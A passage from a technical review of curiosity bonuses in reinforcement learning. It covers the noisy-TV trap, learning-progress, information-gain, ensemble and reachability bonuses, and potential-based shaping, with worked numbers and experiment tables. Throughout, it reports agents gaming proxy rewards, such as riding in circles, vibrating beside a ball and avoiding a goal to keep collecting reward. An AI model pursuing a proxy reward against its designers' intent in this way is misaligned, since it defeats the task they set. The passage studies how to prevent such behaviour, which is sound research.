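Schmidhuber's second 1991 paper already rewarded the agent for improvement in its model, and *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* cites Kaplan and Oudeyer's work of 2007 for the same idea. In its simplest form, the bonus is

bonus = old model's error − new model's error

With the fair coin, the average squared error falls from 2 to 1 and stays there, so a progress bonus rewards the agent during the fall and then averages zero.

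The hard part is measuring the fall, because errors on noise vary from one observation to the next and a single comparison can show an improvement by luck. Learning Progress Monitoring, the method that Hou and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses a second network to smooth this out:

1. A dynamics model predicts the next frame from the current frame and the action.
2. The program takes the logarithm of the mean squared error and stores it in a queue of fixed length.
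3. A second network, the error model, learns from the queue how large an error the previous version of the dynamics model made, on average, after that frame and action.
4. The bonus is the error model's estimate minus the logarithm of the present error. It is zero until the queue has filled.
5. Every N steps, the program trains both networks again.

Because of the logarithm, the bonus measures proportional improvement. Halving the error earns about 0.69, whether the error falls from 2 to 1 or from 0.002 to 0.001. So in principle, an agent could earn as much by refining an almost perfect prediction of a blank wall as by discovering that a coin is fair.

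Hou and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the bonus is zero exactly when the model has gained no information from the data, and is otherwise at least a fixed multiple of the information gained. They call the bonus a "monotone indicator" of information gain, which is more than the theorem shows. The theorem gives only a lower bound on the bonus, so a transition that gives the model less information could still earn a larger bonus. The proof also averages the old error over possible settings of the model's weights, while the program averages it over recent transitions.

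The first test of the bonus used pairs of handwritten digits and no agent. An image of a 0 was always followed by the same image, and an image of a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. The bonus reached zero for both the predictable and the random pairs after about 150 training steps.

They then let agents explore a three-room maze with 2,176 possible positions, with the bonus as the only reward and ten runs per method. The table gives the number of positions the agents visited:

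| Maze | Learning progress | Best result in that maze |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | about 1,269 | 1,276 (a bonus based on distance in time) |
| A wall of changing static | 1,434 | 1,434 (learning progress) |
| Standing still shows a random photograph | 1,340 | 1,340 (learning progress) |

The figure of 1,269 is calculated from the reported average of 1,347.6 and the two noisy results. Hou and colleagues write that their method covered the most positions in all three mazes, but their figures put it a close second without noise. Its agents also covered more positions with noise than without, which theories of curiosity don't predict, so differences of about a hundred positions may be chance.

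In Montezuma's Revenge, the bonus declined as the agent finished exploring the places it knew, then jumped when the agent entered an unseen region after about 20 million steps. The agent was scoring by then, while an agent using random network distillation needed 50 million steps to start scoring. A progress bonus should behave this way when the program can measure progress well.

### Rewarding information

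Learning progress infers from falling errors that the model has learned something. A Bayesian agent can measure what it has learned directly, because it assigns a probability to each way the world might be. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define the information gain as

bonus = H(beliefs before the observation) − H(beliefs after it)

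where H is entropy, the measure of uncertainty used earlier for coins and television channels. Here it applies to the agent's beliefs about the world instead of to the next observation.

Suppose the agent thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, so its uncertainty is 1 bit. If it sees a tail, the coin must be fair, and the information gain is the full bit. If it sees a head, the probability that the coin is two-headed rises to two thirds, and the gain is only about 0.08 bits. The probability of a tail is one quarter, so the expected gain from the first flip is about 0.31 bits. Once the agent has seen a tail, the gain from further flips is zero, but a bonus for surprise would still be 1 bit for each flip.

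Caron and colleagues prove that bonuses of this kind converge to zero once the agent is sufficiently certain about how its environment works. They want this property because a lasting bonus can change which policy is best.

Computing this bonus exactly would require a probability for every possible setting of a neural network's weights, which is infeasible. Caron and colleagues credit VIME, a 2016 method by Houthooft and co-workers, with first using information gain as a bonus of this sort. VIME approximates the probabilities with a network whose weights are distributions. Caron and colleagues also discuss other approximations, including groups of separately trained networks and Gaussian processes, which attach an uncertainty to each prediction.

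### Rewarding disagreement

Groups of networks, called ensembles, also give the simplest bonus of this family, which Pathak and co-workers proposed in 2019:

bonus = variance of the models' predictions

The program trains several models of the environment from different starting weights. Their predictions differ where data are scarce and converge as data accumulate. Suppose three models of the fair coin begin by predicting +1, 0 and −1, which gives a variance of about 0.67. After enough flips, all three predict 0 and the variance is 0, although each is still wrong by 1 on every flip.

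With complicated noise, the models may take very long to agree. *How to Stay Curious* tested ensembles in Minigrid, a set of simple grid worlds made of rooms and doors, where one action did nothing except replace about half of the agent's next observation with random numbers. The ensemble agents explored as well with this noise as without it. But they got trapped in Super Mario Bros and Space Invaders, where the noise action showed a random photograph in place of the game. In Mario, they did considerably worse with random pixels than with photographs.

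Ensembles can also fail in the opposite way. *Curiosity in Hindsight* notes that the models often settle on the same output too early, especially when they are large. An agent would then lose its bonus for places it still knows little about.

### Subtracting the noise the model expects

Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, proposed a cheaper method that needs only one network. It predicts the next frame and also how far off that prediction is likely to be. The bonus is

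bonus = squared prediction error − η × predicted variance

with both parts added up over the pixels. To train the network, the program minimises

squared error ÷ predicted variance + λ × log(predicted variance)

Raising the predicted variance shrinks the first part and increases the second, so the network does best to predict a high variance only where its errors are large. The best variance for any pixel is its average squared error divided by λ.

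For the coin, the average squared error settles at 1. If λ = 1, the predicted variance is also 1, so the bonus is zero when η = 1. The experimenters used η = 2 in the video games. With λ = 1, that setting would make the bonus for each coin flip −1, so the agent would lose reward by watching the coin. With η = 2 and λ = 10, the predicted variance is only 0.1 and the bonus is 0.8, so most of the attraction remains.

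Results from Mario fit this calculation. With η = 2 and λ = 1, the agent's greatest distance was 616 without a noise action and 715 with one. With λ = 10, it was 1,092 without noise and 451 with it. In Minigrid, the remedy failed at a smaller λ. With λ = 0.1, the agent visited 100 new states without noise and 92 with it, but with λ = 1 it visited 85 without noise and 5 with it. (These counts come from an early version of the code that recorded only one of 16 parallel copies of the agent.) The experimenters attribute this to Minigrid's mostly empty observations, because of which the network tended not to predict any variance. So the remedy works when λ suits the environment, and a designer has to find that value by trial.

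### Bonuses that seemed immune

The same experiments tested how well older bonuses cope with noise that the agent triggers. Random network distillation, which researchers usually assumed was safe, explored well in Minigrid without the noise action and badly with it. In Mario and Space Invaders, where the bonus was the only reward, the noise trapped agents using random network distillation, ensembles and the inverse-dynamics bonus. Only the agent that subtracted the predicted variance kept exploring. *How to Stay Curious* suggests that the older methods fail when the trap contains many new states, which agrees with the earlier reasoning about a television whose images never repeat.

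In the games without noise, random network distillation and the inverse-dynamics bonus did better than the new method, which roughly matched plain pixel prediction. The new method predicts raw pixels, which makes it a weak explorer to begin with.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues also found a trap that occurs naturally in the Atari game Bank Heist, where the player drives through mazes robbing banks and avoiding police cars. Each time the car leaves a maze and re-enters, the banks move to random positions. An agent with only the inverse-dynamics bonus learned to leave and re-enter endlessly, dropping dynamite as it went, because its model could predict neither the explosions nor where the banks would appear.

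The attraction to noise raised the agent's game score. According to Mavor-Parker and colleagues, banks sometimes reappeared on top of the agent's car, so the agent robbed them without seeking them out. As the score rose, the agent covered less and less of the maze. When they subtracted the predicted variance from the inverse-dynamics bonus, the agent covered more of the maze but scored fewer points.

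The experimenters acknowledge that the method is not guaranteed to subtract only the irreducible part of the error, and that its variance estimates become unreliable on unfamiliar data, which is where a curious agent is supposed to go. The network also learns its variance from all the error that remains, so a rule it is too weak to learn is treated as noise and stops earning a bonus. This prevents capture by things that only look random, but it can also make the agent ignore something it could have learned with more training.

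### Explaining the noise afterwards

In *Curiosity in Hindsight*, Jarrett and co-workers leave the noise in and change what the model has to predict. They give the example of a player who bets on a die showing six and loses. Nobody could have predicted the loss, but afterwards the player can infer that the die showed one to five, and given that, the loss follows from the rules. A player who didn't know the rules could not have made this inference and could still learn from further bets.

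The method does the same with networks:

1. After each step, a generator network receives the state, the action and what actually happened. It outputs a list of numbers Z, which should describe the part that was down to chance.
2. A reconstructor network receives the state, the action and Z, and tries to reproduce what happened.
3. A critic network estimates how much Z reveals about the state and the action. It learns to tell the Z that belongs to a given step from those of other steps.
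4. The bonus is a weight times the reconstruction error, plus the critic's estimate.

The critic stops the generator from copying the whole outcome into Z, which would make the reconstruction perfect every time and leave the agent with no curiosity bonus.

When a television jumps among four channels at random, Z only has to encode the channel number. The reconstructor can then reproduce the picture exactly, and the number carries no information about the state or the action, so the bonus falls to zero. But what the agent sees on entering an unexplored room depends on where it was and what it did. If Z encoded the room, it would carry information about the state, and the agent would earn a bonus from the critic's estimate. If Z left the room out, the agent would earn a bonus from the reconstruction error. Either way, the bonus lasts until the reconstructor has learned the room.

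Jarrett's group proves that, if the reconstruction error is weighted heavily enough, the bonus is never smaller than the gap between the world's true behaviour and the model's version of it. The bonus also vanishes when the networks are optimal, provided they can represent the world. If they can't, errors remain and the agent keeps collecting a bonus for them, as with the earlier model that could not combine two switches.

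"Curiosity in Hindsight" adds its method to BYOL-Explore, a prediction-error bonus that uses features from a slowly updated copy of the agent's own encoder. The paper tests three kinds of noise, with three runs each, in a small maze with four markers to reach and no task reward. When blocks moved around at random, the original agent got little further than the second marker, while the hindsight version reached all four. When each frame had a one-in-four chance of being covered in static, the hindsight version took slightly longer but did as well. When doing nothing triggered the static, the original agent chose to do nothing over and over, and the performance of random network distillation also fell sharply. The hindsight version did as well as it had in the maze without noise.

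In Montezuma's Revenge with sticky actions and no task reward, the original method made almost no progress, while the version with hindsight found most of the rooms. Without sticky actions, the two did equally well. The version with hindsight also did better in the large majority of the ten hardest Atari games for exploration, but these results come from a single run per game.

In Bank Heist, the modified agent scored far more than the original, and Jarrett's group used the score as a measure of exploration. Mavor-Parker and colleagues had found that a trapped agent could score highly in the same game while exploring less. Both results may be right because the agents differ, but the score is poor evidence of exploration in this game.

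### Rewarding what takes effort to reach

Savinov and colleagues reward an observation only if the agent would need many steps to reach it from anything it has seen during the current attempt. A new picture on the television earns no reward, however surprising it is, because it is only one step away from the old one.

The program has to estimate distances in steps from images alone. A network looks at two observations and outputs a number near 1 if the agent could get from one to the other within k steps, and near 0 if it could not. It learns from the agent's own experience, where two frames close together in time count as reachable, and two frames far apart in time count as unreachable. During an attempt, the program does the following at each step:

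1. It compares the present observation with every observation in memory.
2. It takes the 90th percentile of the results as the similarity. The maximum would be the natural choice, but one mistaken comparison could then cancel the bonus.
3. It pays bonus = α × (0.5 − similarity), where α sets the size of the bonus.
4. It stores the observation only if the bonus exceeds a threshold.

A similarity of 0.1 gives the agent a bonus of 0.4α, and a similarity of 0.9 gives it a penalty of 0.4α. The program needs a threshold for storing frames because the previous frame is always one step away, so if it stored every frame, nothing would ever be new. The program empties the memory at the end of each attempt.

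In the DMLab mazes, the agent with the prediction-error bonus learned to fire at walls. Firing is one step away from not firing, so it earns almost nothing here, and Savinov and colleagues did not see the dramatic firing in their own agents. They tested two versions of their bonus. In one, the program trained the distance network beforehand on random behaviour. In the other, it trained the network while the agent learned. For comparison, the table repeats the scores of the agent with the prediction-error bonus and adds those of the agent whose bonus uses its true position on the map. All are averages of 30 runs:

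| Test | Prediction error | Reachability, trained beforehand | Reachability, trained during learning | True position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points, goal sometimes in the starting room | 23.8 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 56.7 |
| Points, goal never in the starting room | 11.2 | 24.7 | 40.5 | 54.3 |
| Points, maze with doors | 2.7 | 8.5 | 19.8 | 29.4 |
| Area covered, no task reward | 72 | 475 | 472 | 796 |
| Area covered, no task reward and no firing | 87 | 492 | 457 | 795 |

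A goal is worth 10 points. In the second maze, the better version reached it about four times per attempt, and the agent with the prediction-error bonus reached it about once. The better version also covered more than six times as much ground. In an easier Doom maze, where agents with either bonus eventually solved the task every time, the reachability agent learned at least twice as fast.

The method did not clearly harm performance on tasks with frequent rewards. On a puzzle with keys and doors, the version trained beforehand scored lower than an agent without a bonus (19.9 against 22.8), but the version trained during learning scored 22.9.

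The protection depends on how well the distance network works. Hou and colleagues' test with handwritten digits included a related bonus, which measures how far apart observations are in time, and it stayed higher for the random pairs than for the predictable ones. A reachability bonus removes the attraction to the television, but like other episodic bonuses it doesn't run out, so it leaves a permanent incentive to explore.

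### Several remedies in one test

Few experiments compare these methods on the same problem. Hou and colleagues ran one in a continuous version of Mountain Car, in which a car's state is just its position and velocity. They removed the usual rewards, placed three reward points at random, and divided the possible states into 100 cells. In the noisy version, the agent could use an extra control that froze the car and returned random numbers as the observation. The table shows the share of cells that agents visited, averaged over five runs:

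| Bonus | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Distance in time | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error minus predicted variance | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Prediction error, inverse-dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Adding one noise control took the inverse-dynamics agent from nearly the best coverage to the worst. The learning-progress agent lost the least coverage, but without noise it was well behind three of the others. With noise, its lead over the disagreement agent was smaller than the 14.6-point spread between its own runs.

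Subtracting the predicted variance did badly in both versions, although it was the only method that withstood the noise in Mavor-Parker and colleagues' games. Its sensitivity to λ could explain this, but so could many differences between a car with two state variables and a video game. In both studies, the experimenters' own method did best with noise.

### Learning things that don't matter

Even if one of these remedies worked perfectly, so that the agent earned a bonus only for true and lasting knowledge, the agent could still neglect its task, because a fact can be new and learnable without being useful.

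Suppose a wall of 1,000 switches replaces the coin for the agent whose goal is 50 steps away and worth 1. Each switch has a fixed but unknown position, so there is no noise, and reading one takes one step and gives one bit of information. With a bonus of 0.01 per bit, reading another switch always earns the agent more than the 0.00605 it loses by delaying the goal for a step. It therefore reads all 1,000 and reaches the goal after 1,050 steps, by which time the goal's discounted value has fallen from about 0.6 to about 0.00003.

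This capture is temporary, because by the second attempt the agent has learned every switch and walks straight to the goal. Caron and colleagues' proof that the bonus fades covers this case, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent learns the useful facts first. The bonus may not fade if there are always new facts to learn. In DMLab, where every maze is new, an agent could spend each attempt studying the walls.

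Something similar happened in Bank Heist. The agent that predicted raw pixels and subtracted its predicted variance learned to leave the banks alone, because the police don't chase a car that robs none. It then explored the mazes undisturbed, in episodes so long that some outlasted the training budget. Of its five runs, two explored well, two extremely well, and one eventually stopped exploring. The exploration was a success, and the agent lost no reward because it trained without a task reward, but it had learned to avoid robbing banks, which is the goal of the game.

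### Getting more reward for less evidence

Viteri and colleagues show that some bonuses for changes in belief can even be bad at gathering information. All four that they compare pass the alarm test, in which the agent must choose between a useful report and a meaningless display, as long as later rewards count for less than earlier ones. Random noise doesn't change the agent's beliefs, so it earns nothing. The four differ in how they measure a change:

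- Information gain is the fall in entropy, as defined above.
- The Brier reward adds up the squared changes in the probabilities of all possible worlds.
- The Absolute reward adds up the changes themselves, ignoring their sign.
- The Hellinger reward takes the square root of every probability first, and then adds up the squared changes.

In a second test, the agent doesn't know which of 16 equally likely worlds it is in, which amounts to not knowing four bits. It can learn all four at once, or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. The total rewards, without discounting, work out as follows:

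| Reward | Four bits at once | Three bits, one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 | 3 |
| Brier | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Absolute | 1.88 | 3 |
| Hellinger | 1.50 | 1.76 |

The reason is easiest to see in the Absolute reward. Learning one bit rules out half of the remaining worlds and doubles the probability of the others. This shifts half of the total probability, and the reward counts both the loss and the gain, so it comes to 1. Each bit earns 1 however many the agent already knows, so learning three in a row earns 3. Learning all four at once raises the true world's probability by 15/16 and lowers the others' by 15/16 in total, for a reward of 1.88.

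An agent with the Absolute or Hellinger reward therefore prefers the slower path, and can never do better than guess the fourth bit. This preference holds for every discount factor from 0.9 up to 1. Information gain and the Brier reward avoid this problem because each step's expected reward is the change in a single running score, so splitting the evidence into smaller pieces does not increase the total.

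Information gain also has a flaw if the agent sums its rewards forever without discounting. In the alarm world, every policy earns exactly 2 bits, whether or not it inspects the machine. Long silence makes a future alarm less and less likely, so the average uncertainty shrinks to zero either way. But an agent that did not inspect the machine can still be wrong about a world where the alarm rings very late.

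That failure depends on there being infinitely many possible worlds. Viteri and colleagues prove that when the number is finite and the agent starts by giving each world a nonzero probability, undiscounted information gain always ranks one policy above another if it gathers strictly better evidence. One policy's evidence is strictly better if its records could be used to reproduce whatever the other policy would have observed, but not the reverse.

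Viteri and colleagues also construct a score that works for any set of worlds. It measures how badly the agent's records reproduce each experiment on a long list, and combines the errors, weighting each experiment. No algorithm can calculate this score in general. In a small planning study of 22 sets of worlds, a simplified version left smaller errors on longer experiments than the Brier reward in 18 cases, tied in two, and did worse in two. However, they designed this comparison after looking at the cases, and an earlier benchmark with a planned test produced no wins over Brier.

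The weights determine which evidence matters most, and curiosity alone gives no way to choose them. In another of their examples, there are two unknown bits and the agent can read only one, and neither choice provides better evidence than the other. Suppose one bit says which of two doors leads to the goal, and the other gives the colour of a lamp the agent will never need. Reading either one gains one bit of information, so the agent has no reason to prefer the bit about the doors.

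## Can a bonus be built so that it cannot displace the task?

The remedies so far change what the bonus measures, but even an exact measure of information gives the agent no reason to prefer useful information. Designers can instead keep the measure and change how the program awards the bonus, so that it can still guide the agent during learning but every policy receives the same total.

### The theorem of 1999

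In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal and gave it an extra reward for making progress. It learned to ride in small circles, which kept earning the extra reward without reaching the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell described a football robot that got a reward for touching the ball, so it stood next to the ball and vibrated. In 1999 they proved which added rewards avoid this problem. The review *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) covers their result and its later extensions.

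The designer attaches a number Φ(s), called the potential, to every state s. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, the program adds

F = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the task reward. An added reward of this form is a potential-based reward. According to the theorem, adding it leaves the set of best policies exactly as it was, whatever potential the designer chooses.

The proof is a sum in which almost everything cancels. Over the first three steps, the discounted total of the added reward is

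(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂))

The first step contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel. The Φ(s₂) terms cancel in the same way, and after T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left. If the potential is bounded, the γᵀ term shrinks to zero as T grows, leaving −Φ(s₀). The agent can't influence its starting state, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same.

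Conversely, an added reward that depends only on the state, the action and the next state is safe in every environment only if it is potential-based, apart from trivial changes such as multiplying the task reward by a positive number. Other rewards may be safe in a particular environment, but the designer can be sure of this only by knowing something about that environment.

### The television as a potential

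Suppose the state in front of the television has a potential of 1, every other state has a potential of 0, and γ is 0.99. The agent receives 0.99 × 1 − 0 = 0.99 when it arrives and 0.99 × 1 − 1 = −0.01 for each further step it stays. If it stays forever, these penalties have a discounted total of −0.99, which exactly cancels the arrival bonus. If it leaves, it receives −1 on the way out, and the discounted total for the visit is also zero, however long it stayed.

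In the earlier coin example, a plain bonus of 0.01 per step was enough to keep the agent from its goal. With the potential instead, watching is worth nothing and the agent should walk to the goal. That remains true if the designer multiplies the potential by 1,000, so there is no threshold weight β above which the agent is captured.

The 0.99 on arrival can still affect an agent that is learning, because it comes before the negative rewards. Wiewiora showed in 2003 that, for an agent that keeps its value estimates in a table, a potential-based reward has the same effect as starting the table at Φ(s) instead of zero, provided the agent's choices depend only on the differences between the values of its actions. The potential is therefore a first guess about which states are good, which experience corrects. If a television has a high potential, the guess is bad and the agent loses some time.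 Ng, Harada and Russell suggested using the true value of each state as its potential, which would be the perfect guess, but a designer who already knew those values would have little need to train the agent.

Time limits can stop the bonuses from cancelling. If an episode ends after 50 steps while the agent is watching television, the agent keeps the leftover term, 0.99⁵⁰ × 1, or about 0.605. Grześ fixed this in 2017 by setting the potential to zero at the end of every episode. An agent still in front of the television then loses 1 on its last step, which brings the total back to zero.

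### Why ordinary bonuses don't have this form

A count-based or prediction-error bonus rewards the agent for reaching a state and subtracts nothing when it leaves. Burda and colleagues found an agent moving back and forth between two rooms in Montezuma's Revenge, and it received a bonus in each direction. If the bonus were instead the discounted change in a potential Φ, the agent would receive γΦ(B) − Φ(A) for going from room A to room B and γΦ(A) − Φ(B) for returning. At γ = 0.99, these add up to a loss of 1% of Φ(A) + Φ(B).

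Ordinary bonuses also depend on what the agent has seen before, while the 1999 theorem covers only potentials that are fixed for each state. In 2012, Devlin and Kudenko extended the theorem to potentials that change during training, as long as the program uses the old state's potential at the time the agent leaves it and the new state's potential at the time the agent arrives. But a designer still had to supply a potential, and a curiosity bonus is attractive because nobody has to say in advance which states are desirable.

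Designers therefore used bonuses that they knew could change the best policy. The risk seemed worth taking because, in tasks with rare rewards, an agent without a bonus often learned nothing. Designers could also lower β until the bad behaviour stopped. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) object in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* that lowering β may also remove the bonus's benefit and that it offers no guarantee in general.

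Information gain is a partial exception. It equals the change in a potential, the negative entropy of the agent's beliefs, if later rewards count as much as earlier ones. This is why every policy in the alarm world of Viteri and colleagues earned the same 2 bits.

### Taking the bonus back

In 2015, Harutyunyan and co-workers proposed a way to convert arbitrary rewards into potential-based ones, but Behboudian and co-workers proved in 2022 that it protects only the first action of an episode. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) gives a conversion that works for most curiosity bonuses and needs no hand-made potential.

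They start from the fact that any reward is the difference between two totals. If U is the discounted sum of all the bonuses still to come in the episode, then

bonus now = U(now) − γ·U(next step)

This already has the potential-based form, with −U as the potential. The program doesn't need to know U, because it can calculate the bonus directly. Only the end of the episode causes trouble, since U at the start depends on what the agent is going to do. The program therefore pays the bonus as usual until the last step, and then subtracts everything it has paid, with interest:

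last payment = −(F₀/γᴺ⁻¹ + F₁/γᴺ⁻² + … + F_{N−2}/γ)

where F₀, F₁ and so on are the bonuses and N is the number of steps in the episode.

Suppose the agent watches television for 100 steps and earns a bonus of 0.01 at each step, with γ = 0.99. The bonuses total 1.00. On step 101, the program subtracts about 1.73 from the agent's reward. Discounted to the start of the episode, the bonuses add up to about 0.63 and the penalty is the same size, so they cancel.

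The proof requires that the bonus at each step not depend on actions the agent takes later. Count-based bonuses, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module and random network distillation meet this condition, but empowerment, which rewards the agent for being in states where its future actions have a lot of influence, does not.

Forbes and colleagues consider the late charge an advantage because an agent has difficulty connecting it with bonuses it earned much earlier. The agent keeps following the bonus for a while and gives it up only where it conflicts with the best policy. The method therefore depends on slow learning, since an agent that understood the charge from the start would have no reason to follow the bonus.

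The delay makes states near the beginning of an episode look good and states near the end look terrible, although in most exploration tasks the goal is at the end. To counter this, the researchers subtract the average bonus from each bonus before adding them up, so that the typical bonus and the typical final deduction are both zero.

They then generalised the method under the name generalized reward matching. A matching function specifies when the program takes back each bonus. It can take a bonus back at any time, all at once or in parts, as long as it subtracts the whole bonus exactly once and never before the agent has received it. If it does so immediately, there is no bonus left. If it waits until the last step, the result is the method just described. If it waits one step, the payment is

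F_t − F_{t−1}/γ

An agent that earned 0.01 from the television on every step would instead get 0.01 on the first step and about −0.0001 on each later step, much like the agent with a potential at the television. The researchers prove that every potential-based reward that leaves the best policies unchanged can take this form, so choosing a matching function is as general as choosing a potential.

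### A locked door and a cliff

The conversions were tested in DoorKey, a small grid world where the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a corner. The task's only reward is 1 for reaching the corner. The bonus was α/n, where n is the number of times the agent has visited its current square during the episode, counted separately with and without the key.

A bonus like this encourages delay. With γ = 0.995, an agent about to reach the goal loses 0.005 by waiting one step. With α = 0.025, another step on a square it has already visited n times earns 0.025/(n + 1). That is more than 0.005 when n is below 4, so the agent gains by lingering on squares it has rarely visited, even though nothing there is random.

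The table shows the results for these settings after 10 million training steps. An episode could last at most 640 steps.

| Agent | Average steps per episode after training | Training steps needed (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 634.8 | did not learn |
| Plain bonus | 62.0 | 6.07 |
| Taken back at the end | 634.7 | did not learn |
| Taken back at the end, average subtracted | 51.2 | 1.26 |
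| Taken back after 10 steps | 37.6 | 1.18 |
| Taken back after 10 steps, average subtracted | 38.0 | 1.19 |
| Taken back after 1 step | 35.7 | 5.86 |
| Taken back after 1 step, average subtracted | 37.5 | 1.67 |

The agent learned the task with the plain bonus, but then took about 25 steps longer than the best agents. Taking the bonus back after 10 steps removed this mild capture and sped up learning. With a smaller bonus (α = 0.005) and γ = 0.99, lingering next to the goal doesn't increase the agent's return, and the conversions made little difference to the final result. The version that took the bonus back at the end, with the average subtracted, learned slightly more slowly than the plain bonus, needing 1.67 million steps against 1.46 million.

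Taking the bonus back at the end provably leaves the best policy unchanged, but the agents in two of the rows had not found the best policy for the reward they were trained on. One version of the method learned nothing, and the other took 51 steps where 37 were enough. The researchers suggest that taking the bonus back late can mislead an agent so badly that it takes a long time to recover. The figures also seem to come from a single training run per row, with 16 copies of the world in parallel, so small differences between rows mean little.

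In their second test, they checked whether a bonus would interfere with a task that doesn't need one. The agent had to walk along the edge of a cliff to a goal 13 moves away. Without a bonus, it found the best route in about 500 episodes. With plain random network distillation, it needed around 4,000 to reach similar rewards. They had made the predictor learn very slowly so that the bonus would not fade on its own. When the conversions had the average subtracted, the agent learned about as fast as it did without a bonus.

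They then lengthened the grid to 50 columns, expecting the agent to need the bonus, but the agent without one scored as well as any of the others. The worst agents took at most about one step more. So in the cliff worlds, the conversions removed the harm a bonus did, but no bonus had shown a clear benefit for them to preserve.

### A potential for what the agent has learned

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell chose a different kind of potential in *BAMDP Shaping*. They use the Bayes-adaptive decision process, in which a state includes the agent's situation and also the complete history of what it has observed. The potential can then depend on the history:

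F = γ·φ(history now) − φ(history one step earlier)

For example, φ could be the number of different places the agent has visited. A history contains everything a bonus could depend on, so designers can turn almost any measure of novelty into a potential.

The 1999 theorem carries over exactly to training a whole learning algorithm rather than one policy. In one test, each new problem had two levers, one that paid out nine times in ten and another that paid out once in ten, and the agent had ten pulls to find the better one. Agents rewarded directly for pulling whichever lever had paid out first stuck with that lever even when it was the bad one. When the researchers used the same count of pulls as a potential, training went faster and still ended with the best strategy.

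In ordinary reinforcement learning, where the program trains a single policy over many episodes, the theorem also requires that the potential be bounded and never decrease during training. Then, for any small margin ε, after some point in training every policy that maximises the total reward earns within ε of the best possible task reward.

The proof uses the cancelling sum again. Over an episode of N steps that begins with history h, the added rewards come to

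γᴺ·φ(history at the end) − φ(h)

The potential φ(h) is fixed when the episode begins, so the policy can affect only the potential at the end. A quantity that never decreases and has an upper limit must eventually almost stop rising. Once the potential can rise by at most ε more, no policy can gain more than ε by pursuing it.

The guarantee is weaker than the one for taking the bonus back, because it is approximate and applies only late in training. Before then, the bonus can change which policy is best and can capture the agent, and the proof gives no estimate of how long this period lasts. For example, a count of different images never decreases, and a television that kept showing new images would keep raising it. The count has a limit, because a screen can show only a finite number of images, but no training run would come near it.

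Prediction error fails the other condition because it rises when the agent turns to the television and falls when the agent looks away. If the error itself were the potential, an agent could arrange to be watching television when the episode ended and keep the leftover term.

### Levers, a hill and a small television

The researchers' simplest demonstration has 100 levers, one of which gives a reward of 10, and a potential equal to the number of different levers tried so far. With γ = 0.9, an agent that has tried k levers gets a bonus of 0.9(k + 1) − k for trying a new one and 0.9k − k for repeating an old one, so the bonus for a new lever is always 0.9 higher. After the agent has tried all 100, every pull adds the same −10 to the task reward, so the potential no longer favours any lever.

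In 32 runs, agents with this potential tried more levers on average than agents without a bonus, and they settled on the lever that paid. The researchers gave other agents a bonus that never runs out, for variety in their last ten pulls. Those agents kept alternating between the right lever and others and so earned less task reward, which shows that lasting capture can occur without any noise in the setting.

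In Mountain Car, the car must reach a flag on a hill but can't get there without first backing up the opposite slope. Each step costs 1 until the car arrives or 200 steps have passed. The researchers compared three ways of rewarding the agent for its distance from the bottom of the valley, with ten runs each:

- A direct reward for distance got the car further up the slopes early in training, but the agent eventually learned to avoid the flag so that it could keep collecting the reward.
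- Distance as an ordinary potential did no damage and gave no help either. The researchers think this is because the car lost the reward again whenever it rolled back.
- The greatest distance reached so far, slightly smoothed, worked as a potential over histories. The agent explored further early on, reached the flag sooner than without a bonus and did not learn to avoid it.

The greatest distance reached so far is bounded, since the track has ends, and it never decreases, so it satisfies both conditions. But to choose this measure, the designer has to know that being far up a slope is useful, and a general curiosity bonus could not supply that knowledge.

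The television demonstration has eight states in a row, with the task reward at the far end. In the second and third states, a "watch TV" action moves the agent at random to one of those two states. The agent's model predicts whichever next state has been most frequent, so it can learn to predict everything except the result of watching, which it gets wrong half the time. With a large enough prediction-error bonus, the agent reliably ended up watching television and earned almost no task reward.

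The conversion splits the bonus into two parts. The first is an ordinary potential equal to a fixed model's error about each state, which makes unfamiliar states attractive. The second is a potential over histories, equal to the best accuracy the agent's model has reached on a fixed set of test transitions. Watching television can't raise that accuracy for long, even if the test set includes the television. In 20 runs, agents with both parts reached the far end sooner than agents without a bonus, and none of the conversions led to a worse final policy. Each part also helped by itself.

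This shows that the conversion is possible, but not that it would work as well in a real environment, because the researchers wrote the fixed model by hand. Its error was 0 at the start, 1 in the next three states and 3 in the last four, so the potential rose towards the reward. An agent would normally have to learn such a model, which might be just as uncertain about places that lead nowhere. The researchers propose updating the model and the test set regularly between episodes. The guarantee then depends on keeping the test set fixed long enough for its potential to level off.

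### Does knowledge expire with the episode?

*BAMDP Shaping* objects to the conversion by Forbes and colleagues, which cancels all of an episode's bonuses at its last step. The paper argues that this is inappropriate if the bonus represents the value of information, because what the agent has observed doesn't become worthless when the episode ends. An agent that learns in one attempt that a corridor is a dead end will still know this in the next one.

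The objection is right about the bonus's meaning, but a reward that makes exploring worthwhile has to change the best policy for a while. In a fixed environment, the best policy for a single episode never explores, because it already takes the best route to the goal. A reward that keeps this policy the best throughout training cannot make exploring worthwhile. It can only tempt a learner that hasn't noticed the deduction that offsets the bonus. The potential over histories allows the best policy to change and limits how long the change can last.

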